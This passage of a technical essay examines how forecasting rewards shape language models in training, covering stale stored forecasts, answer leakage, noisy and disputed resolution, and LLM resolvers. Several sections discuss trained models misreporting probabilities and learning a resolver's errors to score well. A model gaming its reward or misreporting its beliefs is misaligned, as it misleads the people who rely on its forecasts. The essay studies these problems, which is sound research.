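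The 30% example fits this method if the good news is a proxy event with a 40% chance of happening. The forecaster reports that 40% and the probability of the long-term event if the proxy happens (60%) and if it doesn't (10%). From these numbers, the developer can calculate that the proxy would happen before 80% of yes outcomes and be absent before 77% of no outcomes, compared with 100% for both if the proxy were perfect.

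Scoring the proxy question when it resolves rewards honesty only about the 40% probability given for the proxy. A forecaster who changed the other two numbers to 90% and 40% would double the long-term forecast to 60% without affecting the score on the proxy question. Tereick therefore proposes adapting a "truth serum", a payment scheme that compares people's answers with one another. The developer picks two other forecasters at random and checks which of them gave a probability for the proxy closer to the forecaster's. If that person's answer about the long-term event is not also the closer of the two, the forecaster pays a penalty.

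Tereick argues that this works if the same underlying facts drive both events and people's private information is mostly about those facts. In the gold-medal example, these might be the physical limits of computing rather than office politics at a leading AI company. He describes the project as unfinished and has no experimental results. Forecasters can also easily avoid the penalty by colluding. If they all repeat their proxy probability as their long-term one, the two comparisons always agree and no one is penalized, whatever they believe about the distant future. The comparison also can't reveal whether everyone overestimates what a gold medal would mean.

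Tereick also wants to pay the people who write the questions, for instance by how much the proxy is expected to improve the long-term forecast's log score. In the 30% example, the improvement is 0.147, which the developer could pay immediately because it depends only on the forecasts. But if the forecasters said 75% and 0% instead of 60% and 10%, the writer would earn 0.386, even though the long-term forecast would still be 30%. Writers would therefore gain from forecasters who exaggerate how much the proxy reveals.

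## Rewarding a forecast after the model that made it has changed

A person who makes a forecast in January is still there to receive the score in June, but a language model in continuous training has become a different model by then. If a developer updates the model once a day, the score for a three-month question arrives about 90 updates after the forecast, and the score for a ten-year question arrives about 3,650 updates after. Turtel and colleagues' entire training run, described in the first section, took only 160 updates. The updated model might never make the forecast being scored.

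### Training on stored forecasts

The developer could store each forecast and train on it when the question resolves. Let *π*(*y*) be the probability that the current model gives a response *y*, including both its reasoning and its report, and let *A*(*y*) be the response's score minus an average score. To raise the expected score, the training program moves the model's parameters *θ* in the direction

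$$E_{y\sim\pi}\big[A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)\big],$$

where ∇ log *π*(*y*) is the change that makes response *y* more likely. Researchers call this the policy gradient. The average runs over responses from the current model. Stored forecasts came from an older version, *μ*, so averaging over them generally gives a different direction.

Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening and a simple model can report 30%, 50% or 80%. The model has one adjustable number for each report, and a higher number makes that report more likely. The table shows how much rewarding the model with the Brier score raises or lowers each number on average.

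| Report | 30% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.46 |
| Share of the old version's forecasts | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Share of the current version's forecasts | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Push from new forecasts | +0.015 | −0.003 | −0.012 |
| Push from stored forecasts | +0.018 | +0.029 | −0.047 |

Training on new forecasts moves the model towards the honest report of 30%. Training on stored forecasts moves it towards 50%, because that report scores higher than the old version's average of −0.39 and appears twice as often as 30% in the stored data. A report of 50% does not score higher than the current version's average of −0.23. If the program kept training on the same stored forecasts, the model would end up reporting 50% every time, even though every score came from a strictly proper rule.

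The standard correction multiplies each stored sample by its importance ratio, *w*(*y*) = *π*(*y*)/*μ*(*y*). Here the ratio is 8 for a stored report of 30%, 0.75 for 50% and 0.07 for 80%. On average, the weighted samples give exactly the same push as new forecasts would, as long as the old version could have given every response the current one can.

The correction makes the updates noisier. The ratio *w* always averages 1, so its variance is the average of *w*² minus 1, as *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Dividing the number of samples by the average of *w*² gives the effective sample size, roughly the number of new samples that would be equally informative. In the example, the average of *w*² is 6.5, so 1,000 stored forecasts are about as informative as 153 new ones.

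The problem is much worse for real responses, because the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, a realistic length for a forecast with reasoning. At each token, the old version gave two options a probability of 1/2 each, and the current version gives one of them slightly more.

| Current probability of the preferred option | 51% | 52% | 53% | 55% |
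|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the ratio | 0.49 | 3.9 | 35 | 21,000 |
| Effective sample size of 1,000 stored forecasts | 670 | 202 | 28 | about 1 |

A shift of five percentage points per token makes the stored forecasts almost useless. *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in long tasks with many tool calls, where the product of the ratios drifts exponentially with length.

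### How well models learn from old samples

Most research on old samples comes from efforts to save time. Writing long answers is slow, so many developers let some machines keep generating answers while others update the model. The answers then come from a version a few updates old.

In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with a lag of up to 10 updates. They capped the importance ratio at 8, which had delayed failure longer than the other methods they tried for capping or discarding extreme ratios. The effective sample size still collapsed, and accuracy then dropped sharply. In a task with longer responses and tool calls, a similar method failed at a lag of two updates.

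Their own method makes smaller updates when the effective sample size falls, and subtracts from the scores a baseline chosen to minimize noise. With a lag of 10 updates, the model solved 71.6% of the test problems, compared with 72.0% for a model trained without lag, and training took 31% less computing time. Training remained stable at a lag of 128 updates, which would cover a four-month question at one update a day. But the experiments used mathematics problems, which have fixed right answers, so they didn't include the noise that single outcomes add in forecasting.

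Noise may not explain every failure. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), runs with different random seeds made almost identical progress and then all collapsed at the same batch of samples. If a few unlucky samples were the cause, the runs would probably have collapsed at different points. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces collapse to updates that lower a token's probability when the current model already gives it a lower probability than the old model did. According to that paper, old samples still contain useful information, but the usual limits on the ratio discard much of it.

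Other experiments make samples stale by taking several updates from one batch. *BAPO* (2025) found that as samples aged, GRPO training became less stable and the model's outputs lost variety faster. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), average accuracy fell for every algorithm when the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) reports stable training on arithmetic puzzles at 8 and 16 updates per batch without using the ratio, but warns that this may fail with older samples. Bereket and Leskovec's test with ten updates per batch, mentioned earlier, also found no noticeable bias.

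Some of the apparent harm from delay arises because the delayed questions are harder. *DORA* (2026) describes a training system in which answers from the current version of the model were right 58.9% of the time and answers one update old were right 55.6% of the time. The older answers were 47% longer, because harder problems take longer to finish. Among problems of similar difficulty, the accuracy gap disappeared. This shows that a slightly older model answers about as well, but not that training on its answers is harmless.

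The link between a sample's age and its question is a bigger problem for forecasts. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the delay while a model writes an answer from the delay while the finished answer waits to be used, and warns that discarding the oldest samples may remove the harder problems. A forecast spends nearly all its time waiting, and how long it waits can depend on the outcome. In the ten-year example, a program that discarded forecasts more than five years old would discard every forecast whose question resolved no.

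Treating old samples less harshly reduces the bias but does not remove it. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay* makes a sample's priority decay exponentially with age, so the program becomes less likely to reuse it. If the priority of a forecast fell by 10% a year, the best report for the 30% event would be 42%, the same as under a discount factor of 0.9. Huang and colleagues' method would shrink the updates from batches with old forecasts, which also favours outcomes that arrive early. A developer can avoid the bias by holding every forecast until its deadline, but then all the samples are as old as possible.

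### Asking the current model again

Forecasting offers an easier route because once a developer knows whether a war started, they can calculate the score of any report about it, including reports that no version of the model has made. In most reinforcement learning, a stored reward belongs to one action, and nobody knows what another action would have earned. If a chess program loses after moving its queen, for example, that game doesn't show whether moving a rook would have won.

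The developer therefore does not need the old forecast. They can replay the question and score several new forecasts from the current model. In the example with three reports, this gives the push from new forecasts shown in the table, without importance ratios or the noise they add.

Replay works only if the outcome doesn't depend on the report. Turtel and colleagues meet this condition because their events were already over. Mistakes by the separate model that determines the answers add noise, but they don't depend on the forecasting model's report. A developer who replays forecasts that people acted on would need more care, because a different report might have changed the outcome.

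An agent that searches for its own evidence also needs the internet as it was on the forecast date. Ye and colleagues built a dated archive of news articles for this purpose. The agent reads stored copies, so later changes to a website don't affect its evidence.

Replay removes the mismatch between model versions, but developers still have to wait for outcomes. A developer who wants to train a model in 2026 on ten-year questions has to use questions asked in 2016 or earlier, and the current model has probably read about their outcomes.

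### When the model or its search tool knows the answer

Leakage changes the information that the best report depends on. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and a feature of the archived search results points to the actual outcome 80% of the time. The best report in training is then 63% when the feature points to yes and 10% when it points to no, which improves the average Brier score from the −0.21 earned by always reporting 30% to −0.14. In live use, the feature is unrelated to the outcome. If the model still reports 63% and 10% as often as it did in training, its average score falls to −0.28, worse than the −0.25 it would get by always reporting 50%.

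Paleka and colleagues found several cases in which search tools returned information from after the date limit. In one, they searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organization of atomic bomb survivors, and restricted the results to January through September 2024. One result was dated 14 January but mentioned the organization's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Websites often update pages without changing the stated date, and a sidebar can show current news next to an old article.

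Search rankings can leak later information even if every date is right. A search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018 gave prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. The search engine had presumably learned the association later. Paleka and colleagues suggest searching archives with simple word matching or older search models, though either may find less useful evidence. They give examples of such leakage but don't estimate how often it occurs.

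They also warn against relying on a developer's stated training cutoff. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the date of the 15 November meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. News reports in October had discussed a possible visit, so the model may have guessed. The release date is a safer limit, because a model can't have learned about later events unless someone updates it or adds information to its instructions.

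Training can leak answers too. If a model trains on the result of an election before forecasting the party primary that preceded it, the result gives it a strong clue. Putting the questions in chronological order helps, but then the model always trains on events up to the recent past before making its next forecast. Paleka and colleagues point out that this doesn't reproduce the task of forecasting further ahead.

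Developers often test for memory leakage by checking whether a model scores better on events before its cutoff than after it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, ran this kind of check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the models could have memorized the answers, yet four of the five scored significantly better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score. Models legitimately know more about the period around their cutoff, which produces the same pattern in the scores as leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of data on forecasts and outcomes alone can separate the two.

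They then measured leakage under known conditions. They gave two copies of an open model the same additional training text, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes of forecasting questions. Across 988 questions, they randomly varied the number of these documents per question. With no documents, the two copies scored about the same. One document improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

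Even a partial memory of the outcome can remove most of a forecast's error. If leakage moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the outcome, the remaining squared error is (1 − *w*)² times the original, so moving halfway removes 75% of the error. For example, a forecast of 30% for an event that happened would become 65%, and its Brier score would improve from −0.49 to −0.12.

For models already in use, Zhang and Stadie looked for a sudden change in performance at each model's own cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. They compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that related OpenAI models had made in real time, and its advantage dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). Only 60 of the 399 questions were from before the cutoff, however. When they compared GPT-5.5 with models from other companies, the drop was 0.034 and not significant.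 DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.4 also showed no significant drop at their own cutoffs in that comparison.

Despite these null results, the comparison could easily have missed leakage larger than the improvement from training. The smallest effects it could reliably detect were between 0.05 and 0.11, while the best reward in the five-rule experiment improved the Brier score by only 0.021. The study also covers only what models remember, not what they find with search tools.

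Ye and colleagues avoid the most obvious leaks because their base model came out in July 2025 and their training forecasts start that August. But a developer who switches to a newer base model has to drop every question that resolved before that model's release. Replay therefore suits questions that resolve within months. Replaying ten-year questions that resolved in 2026 would require a model trained on no data from after 2016, which would probably be a poor substitute for a current one.

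### Several forecasts of the same event

Replay lets a trainer pose a question as of any past date, so one resolved event can provide several training tasks. Four forecasts of the same event share an outcome, so they provide less evidence than forecasts of four different events. But each score is still proper on its own, because the honest report on each date depends only on the information available to the model by then.

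Ye and colleagues compared their multi-date model with one trained on only one date per event, with the dates spread evenly over early, middle and late stages. Both models trained on the same events with the same number of sampled forecasts per update, but the multi-date model had 3,965 different tasks and the single-date model had 1,028. On the main test set, using the Brier scale from −2 to 0, the multi-date model scored −0.626, compared with −0.668 for the single-date model and −0.731 before training. The multi-date model's top answer was right 50.5% of the time, compared with 47.2% for the single-date model.

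| Time until the question closed | Under 3 days | 3–7 days | 7–14 days | Over 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in Brier score from several dates | 0.017 | 0.035 | 0.051 | 0.072 |

The gain was largest for the earliest forecasts, which is encouraging for long waits, though these forecasts were made only weeks ahead. The multi-date model may also have benefited simply from having almost four times as many tasks. A comparison with 3,965 separate events, each forecast once, would show how much of the gain comes from revisiting the same event.

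In another version, the agent kept a notebook of its current probability, evidence and open questions, and read it before the next forecast. It did slightly worse than the version without a notebook on both test sets, scoring −0.630 on the main one. Ye and colleagues suggest that the reward may explain this. A note written in week one can improve the forecast in week three, but the training program credits the note only with the week-one score, so it could not directly reinforce notes that helped later forecasts. Another possible explanation is that early notes tied the agent too closely to its first impression.

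Crediting notes for later scores might help, but the program would have to avoid applying that credit to the early report. As with the chain of forecasts in the previous section, rewarding each report only with its own score keeps honest reporting optimal.

### Whether the model has to care about its score

Some researchers think of a trained model as an agent that expects a reward and acts to get it, as the word "incentive" suggests. On this view, a model that knows how its developer will score it may work out the best report in advance. Others see reward as a form of selection. The training program samples outputs, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so no version of the model needs to know or care about its score. If a forecast made in January is scored in June, the version that made it may no longer exist, and the reward only changes its successor.

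For questions like those in training, the two views often predict the same reports. If a program gives yes answers double weight, selection pushes the model towards the tilted report, and an agent that wants the reward would choose it too. The views predict different reports when the reward the model expects is not the one that shapes its updates.

| Situation | If the model anticipates reward | If reward only selects outputs |
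|---|---|---|
| The program secretly gives yes double weight | Honest reports until the model discovers the weight | Reports rise as training continues |
| The instructions describe a double weight that the program never applies | Tilted reports, possibly from the start | No lasting tilt |
| The question will resolve after training ends | Less effort, or exaggeration if only a yes can still count | The same habits as on similar scored questions |
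| The score is proper, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation | Honest reports | Overconfident reports |

The GRPO experiments provide evidence on the last row. A model that chose its forecasts to maximize its expected score would have reported honestly in both of Ye and colleagues' Brier runs, with or without the division. Instead, the division made the trained model overconfident, and its forecasts got worse as training went on. The minimal model in Bereket and Leskovec's artificial test couldn't anticipate anything, yet its forecasts still moved to the extremes. So a model can misreport without aiming for a high score. The stored forecasts at the start of this section would similarly push the model towards 50%, although 30% has the highest expected score.

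The notebook result also fits the selection view, since an agent that cared about its total score would have had a reason to write useful notes even without separate credit for them. But the evidence is weak, because the agent may have tried to write useful notes and been bad at it.

Models may still be able to anticipate rewards. In Maresca's market experiment, copies of GPT-5.2 responded to the cost of waiting described in their instructions, without any training on the task. Selection could also produce this ability. If a developer trained one model under many scoring rules and described the current rule in each prompt, the model would score highest by reading the description and adjusting its report to fit. Training under a single fixed rule would favor that ability much less.

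A developer could test the second row of the table by telling a trained forecaster that early yes answers count double, while still training it on the ordinary Brier score. If its reports changed before the first update, that would show that it responds to the reward it expects, but the developer would also have to check that it wasn't using the description as a hint about the answer.

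## Noisy, ambiguous and disputed resolution

The incentives described so far depend on the question being resolved correctly. But somebody has to decide what happened, and the forecaster is scored on that decision even if it is wrong.

Suppose a question asks whether two countries will sign a trade agreement this year. The resolver, meaning the person or program that settles the question, may make a mistake, such as missing a signing that got little press. The wording may fit both answers, as when the countries sign a framework but leave the tariffs for later. The platform may void the question because the website named in its rules has shut down. Or people with money at stake may contest the ruling and pressure the resolver. Each of these possibilities changes the best report differently.

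### Random errors in the record

Let *e*₀ be the chance that the resolver records a yes when the event didn't happen, and *e*₁ the chance that it records a no when the event did. A forecaster with belief *q* then expects a recorded yes with probability

$$p^* = q(1-e_1) + (1-q)e_0 = e_0 + (1-e_0-e_1)\,q.$$

Under a strictly proper rule, forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the probability of the answer used for scoring, so *p*\* is the best report. The table uses a 3% chance of a false yes and a 10% chance of a false no.

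| Belief | 0.1% | 2% | 30% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best report | 3.1% | 4.7% | 29.1% | 46.5% | 81.3% |

Errors of this kind change the best report, whereas the chance inherent in a correctly recorded outcome only makes training noisier. Here they pull every report towards 23%, the only belief for which the best report stays the same. The shift is larger in percentage points for a 90% belief, but the proportional shift is largest for rare events. Out of 1,000 events that each have a 2% chance, about 20 happen and the resolver records 18 of them. It also records about 29 that never happened, so most of the recorded yes answers are false. Equal error rates wouldn't fix this, since with 5% each the best report for a 2% belief is 6.8%.

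Waiting can make this worse. Suppose a program checks the ten-year question once a year and each time has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that the event has happened, which closes the question. An event that never happens then has a 9.6% chance of being recorded as a yes, so the best initial report for a forecaster who believes the event has a 30% chance rises from 30% to 36.7%.

*Future-as-Label* used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the resolver. Turtel and colleagues argue that its errors only added noise, because it never saw the forecasts. But the formula shows that such errors still shift the best report, and the paper doesn't give the error rate needed to calculate the size of the shift.

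### Scoring against a faulty record

A developer who knows the error rates can undo the shift by changing the score. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, adapted a method from machine learning with mislabelled data. For any strictly proper score *S*, they replace the usual payments with

$$\varphi(p,1)=\frac{(1-e_0)S(p,1)-e_1S(p,0)}{1-e_0-e_1}, \qquad \varphi(p,0)=\frac{(1-e_1)S(p,0)-e_0S(p,1)}{1-e_0-e_1},$$

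where the 1 or 0 is now the recorded answer. If the event really happened, the record shows a yes with probability 1 − *e*₁ and a no with probability *e*₁. In the average of the two payments the *S*(*p*, 0) terms cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{(1-e_1)(1-e_0)-e_1e_0}{1-e_0-e_1}\,S(p,1)=S(p,1).$$

The same calculation works if the event didn't happen. The forecaster's average score is therefore the same as it would be with a perfect record, so honesty is optimal again. With the error rates above and the Brier score, a report of 2% earns −1.071 after a recorded yes and +0.033 after a recorded no. If the event happened, these average to −0.96, the ordinary Brier score for that report.

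The correction makes the reward noisier because it multiplies the difference between the payments for a recorded yes and a recorded no by 1/(1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁). This factor is 1.15 here but would be 5 if both error rates were 40%. If the two rates add up to 100%, the record contains no information about the event, so no formula can correct for the errors.

A developer who misjudges the error rates reintroduces a bias. The best report becomes the probability of a recorded yes minus the assumed false-yes rate *e*₀, all divided by one minus the sum of the two assumed error rates. The table shows this report for a 2% belief when the true false-yes rate is 3% and the developer assumes the correct false-no rate.

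| Assumed false-yes rate | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best report | 4.2% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 0% |

A mistake of one percentage point therefore changes the report by about half. The log score is riskier because, at an assumed rate of 5%, "yes" effectively gets a negative weight. A forecaster who reports 0% then has an unlimited expected reward unless the developer clips the report.

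Liu and Chen mainly studied questions nobody can check, where another participant's answer has to serve as the record. They estimate that record's error rates from three frequencies: how often one person says yes, how often two people both say yes to the same question, and how often three do. These are enough to solve for both error rates if the developer also knows whether yes or no is more often the true answer. But the method assumes that people's errors are independent given the truth, so it treats agreement caused by a shared misconception as evidence of accuracy.

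The paper's tests on seven sets of human answers are consistent with this worry. The estimates were fairly close for questions about US capitals and art prices. For general knowledge, the true rates were 49% for a false no and 45% for a false yes, but the method estimated 35% and 31%. It also substantially underestimated both error rates for identifying skin lesions. In a forecasting contest with more than 1,000 participants and over 100 geopolitical questions, the participants' scores calculated without outcomes tracked their true Brier scores well. The surrogate score was also one of the five that Wang and colleagues used to identify good forecasters.

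*Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a practical use of surrogate scores. The US defence research agency DARPA wanted to know how likely some 3,000 findings in the social and behavioural sciences were to hold up if the studies were repeated. Researchers would repeat only about 100 of the studies with newly collected data and test another 150 or so on existing data, and the results would take a year. The project therefore ranked participants by surrogate score and awarded monthly prizes. Participation rose after the prizes began. Survey forecasts weighted by the scores also agreed closely with prices in the project's prediction markets, but the two could easily share mistakes, and the paper had no replication results to check them against. None of these tests shows whether people stay honest when a surrogate score decides their pay.

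### Voided questions

Metaculus has historically voided about 8% of its questions, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). A voided question normally earns nothing, so voiding is a form of outcome-dependent weighting. If the platform voids a share *v*₁ of yes cases and *v*₀ of no cases, forecasters do best to report the odds they believe multiplied by (1 − *v*₁)/(1 − *v*₀).

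An overall void rate of 8% can create different incentives depending on which cases are voided. For an event with a 30% chance, voiding the same share of yes and no cases leaves the best report at 30%. The best report is 23.9% (22/92) if all the voided cases would have resolved yes, and 32.6% (30/92) if they would all have resolved no.

Bosse and colleagues had an expert check 100 questions and found three that should have been void. For two, the sources named in the rules didn't publish the necessary data. The third depended on figures that a US government shutdown had stopped officials from collecting. If shutdowns both raise unemployment and stop the collection of unemployment statistics, a question about whether unemployment will pass some level is more likely to be voided when the answer would have been yes.

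With open-date questions, the tilt appears even if the cause of voiding is unrelated to the event. Suppose the source for the ten-year question has a 5% chance of disappearing each year, and the platform then voids the question if it is still open. The source has to last only two years for an event in year two to count, but all ten years for a no to count. The best report is 35%, exactly as if the forecaster discounted by 5% a year, so even a perfectly patient forecaster would have the same reason to exaggerate.

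Some platforms pay out even on questions that can't be decided. Polymarket, for example, can settle them at 50–50. If a scoring program counts this as half a yes and half a no, forecasters have an incentive to shift their reports towards 50%. If there is an 8% chance of such a settlement, whatever the true answer, a forecaster who believes the probability of yes is 30% does best to report 31.6%.

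The safest remedy is to name a backup source in advance so that fewer questions need voiding. A developer can also ask for three probabilities (yes, no and void) and score all three. If a forecaster reports 22%, 70% and 8%, their probability for the event is between 22% and 30%. This range shows how much voiding could matter, though it doesn't give their exact belief.

Voiding questions does no harm when chance alone decides which ones are voided. The plan for the replication markets was to settle only the claims selected for a repeat study, and to divide each payoff by the claim's probability of selection. Like the inverse-probability weights described earlier, this division gives traders the same reason to be accurate on every claim.

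### Forecasting the ruling

If a question's wording is ambiguous, a forecaster may have no single belief about the event. In the trade example, suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance of at least a framework and a 10% chance of a full agreement, and that the resolver is 70% likely to accept a framework. The best report is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10%, or 31%. This is an honest forecast of the ruling, but a reader who wants to know whether tariffs will fall may mistake it for the probability that they will.

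Polymarket shows how far a ruling can differ from the actual outcome. It settles questions through UMA, a blockchain system whose token holders can vote on disputed answers. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, and the answer stands if nobody challenges it within a set period, usually between two hours and two days. A challenge can lead to a vote, in which people with more tokens have more votes and those who vote against the result lose some of theirs. Voters are therefore also paid for predicting the ruling, much like the forecasters who are rewarded for matching one another.

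In 2025 a Polymarket question asked whether Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky would appear in public in a suit between May 22 and June 30. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that people traded more than $200 million on it. Zelensky attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others said it wasn't one because the pieces didn't match or he wore no tie. People proposed and challenged both answers, and holders of UMA tokens finally ruled no. Traders complained that a few large holders had too much power and that the decision was subjective. Hart Lambur, one of UMA's founders, denied that anyone had manipulated the vote.

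After the summit, the facts about Zelensky's clothes were known. A trader who was certain that he had worn a suit, but thought the vote had a 60% chance of finding that he had not, should still have reported 40%.

Resolution can also fail when a question's rules don't cover what happens. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) describes a market on the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship that could mark only one outcome as true, although the organizers declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners. Even a forecaster who had predicted the shared title would not have known from that which outcome would pay out. The paper also warns that large token holders can sway UMA's rulings. If they can, a forecaster's best report depends partly on what those holders want.

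Disputes are rare, but large sums can depend on them. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed answers on Polymarket, or about 1%. Wen and colleagues put the trading volume of disputed markets at $972 million. Rules can also change while a question is open. Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications, most of which came after the system had registered the request for an answer but before anyone had proposed one. An early forecaster may therefore have read a different rule from the one that decided the payment.

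The ruling is even harder to predict when it is ten years away. By then, the resolver may have left, the named institution may have merged with another, and words such as "autonomous" or "at war" may have changed meaning. A long-range forecast therefore includes a guess about how an unknown future resolver will interpret the question's wording.

### Language models as resolvers

Developers increasingly leave resolution to language models because training needs thousands of answers and people are slow to produce them. The expert who checked the 100 questions for Bosse and colleagues took an average of 13 minutes on each.

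Bosse and colleagues built one of the better-documented systems and used it in January 2026 to resolve 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025. Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and each gave an answer. When they disagreed, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, gave a fourth. Of the 100 answers an expert checked, four were wrong. One was a false yes, one was a false no, and two were answers to questions the system should have voided. Bosse and colleagues estimate the error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

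That is good enough to compare forecasters on ordinary questions, but it is little help with rare events. About 70 of the 100 questions had resolved no, so a single false yes suggests a false-yes rate of about 1.4%, and the true rate could plausibly be anything from almost zero to nearly 8%. That range is too wide for a surrogate score, because an error of even one percentage point is large relative to a 2% belief.

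Checking only the recorded yes answers would take less time. In the earlier example with 1,000 rare events, the resolver recorded about 47 as yes. An expert could check those in around ten hours and remove all 29 false ones. Events wrongly recorded as no would remain, so the best report for a 2% belief would be 1.8%.

Other tests found more errors. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, answered 89.3% of Polymarket questions correctly, compared with 98.2% for the answers people gave to UMA. A bot built by UMA reached 99.3% on questions about sports and asset prices. Language models had more trouble working out which of two events came first or how often a politician said a particular word in a speech.

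Combining the answers of several AI models reduced errors only slightly in a test by Kota (2026), reported in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*. Kota gave an OpenAI model, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B the same search results for 1,189 questions from Kalshi. Each model alone was right 81% to 82% of the time, and a vote weighted by their confidence was right 83.4% of the time. A simple majority would have reached about 91% if the models' errors had been independent, but when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong in 77% of cases. This overlap would also mislead anyone who used Liu and Chen's method to estimate the models' error rates from how often they agreed.

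Letting the models read one another's arguments and revise their answers lowered accuracy to 76.1%. Kota attributes this to confident models' arguments leading others to abandon correct answers. The models were right 97.9% of the time on the 47% of questions where they were unanimous and confident, and Kota proposes filtering by agreement this way and sending the rest to people. A developer who discarded the rest instead would void more than half of the questions, quite possibly at different rates for those with yes and no answers.

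All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. Problems with accessing online data could last longer. Bosse and colleagues note that most AI agents struggled with websites that require filling in a form or clicking to load data.

### Learning the resolver's habits

Random resolution errors shift all forecasts by the same formula. But if a resolver has habits, a forecaster that can recognize when they apply can adjust its forecasts question by question.

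When a search found no sign that something had happened, the Gemini agents clearly tended to conclude that it hadn't. This works for a war but not for an entry in an official register. For example, they got wrong a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, because the search results didn't mention the additions. They also never voided a question. All five voids in the full set came from Opus 4.5.

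Suppose a resolver fails to record half of all obscure events but records every famous one. A forecaster who believes an event is 30% likely then gets the best expected score by reporting 15% if the event is obscure and 30% if it is famous. A question's wording usually shows which kind of event it is about, so a trained model could learn to make this adjustment without any direct information about how the resolver works. Its forecasts would look perfectly calibrated as long as the same resolver also resolved the test questions.

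Models can pick up cues of this sort. Paleka and colleagues tested for shortcuts with a small text classifier, which was right about 55% of the time on Metaculus questions and 59% on Manifold questions, where guessing would give 50%. On four-choice questions that a newer language model had written from news, it was right 55% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. These shortcuts came from how people or models write questions as well as from how they resolve them, so the results don't show how much the resolver contributed.

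It can also be hard to tell whether a pattern in resolutions reflects real events or the resolver's errors. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution announces a plan, questions about whether it will act within three months almost always resolve no. They explain this by saying that institutions move slowly, and their manual check, which found only one false no, gives no reason to doubt it. But a resolver that missed obscure announcements would produce the same pattern.

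No experiment described here directly tests whether a forecaster learns its resolver's errors. A developer could do so by training two copies of a model on the same questions, one with a resolver that treats missing news as a no and the other with a resolver that checks original records, then comparing their forecasts on obscure events. The best available evidence is how well a trained model forecasts questions from other sources. The model in *Future-as-Label* improved at least as much on human-written Metaculus questions as on those from its own pipeline, so most of what it learned was probably not specific to its resolver.

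### Wording, panels, partial answers and appeals

Precise wording is the usual defence against ambiguity, and it makes the ruling easier to predict. But it can also make the answer depend on how events are recorded rather than on what happened. The post *Systematizing Epistemics* gives the example of a question about how many people caught COVID-19 in early 2020, which may in practice measure how quickly a country introduced tests. The post notes that forecasters want clear rules, while readers want an answer to the intended question. It recommends stating the purpose in the question and naming the person or system that will make the final decision. In the discussion below it, one suggestion is to let the purpose decide only when the wording is ambiguous, but a commenter objects that people disagree about what is clear.

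Some evidence suggests that better wording can prevent only some disputes. Wen and colleagues showed four language models the rules of 549 disputed Polymarket questions and 549 undisputed ones. The best model told them apart with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mostly from events, such as conflicting reports or slow official confirmation. That conclusion may be too strong, since the models could have missed ambiguities that a lawyer would notice, and the argument over Zelensky's clothes was about the meaning of one word.

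In the same study, five models ruled on 259 disputed questions, and their rulings matched UMA's final answer in 71% to 90% of cases. A model might therefore be a cheaper substitute for a vote, although matching the token holders' answer doesn't show that a ruling is correct. The models were instructed to search only for information from before UMA's ruling, but this doesn't guarantee that they never saw the ruling.

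A panel can average out careless mistakes, but settling an ambiguous question by majority vote hides how divided the panel was. Suppose each of 101 panel members independently has a 60% chance of calling an outfit a suit. The majority will say yes 98% of the time, so a forecaster's best report is 98%, even though 40% of the panel is expected to say no.

The developer can avoid this by treating the share of the panel that said yes as a partial outcome, like the stand-in forecasts described earlier. The best report is then the expected share, 60%, and a reader can see that the answer depends on interpretation. But a 60% forecast could mean either that the event is likely or that its definition is disputed, unless the developer asks about the two separately.

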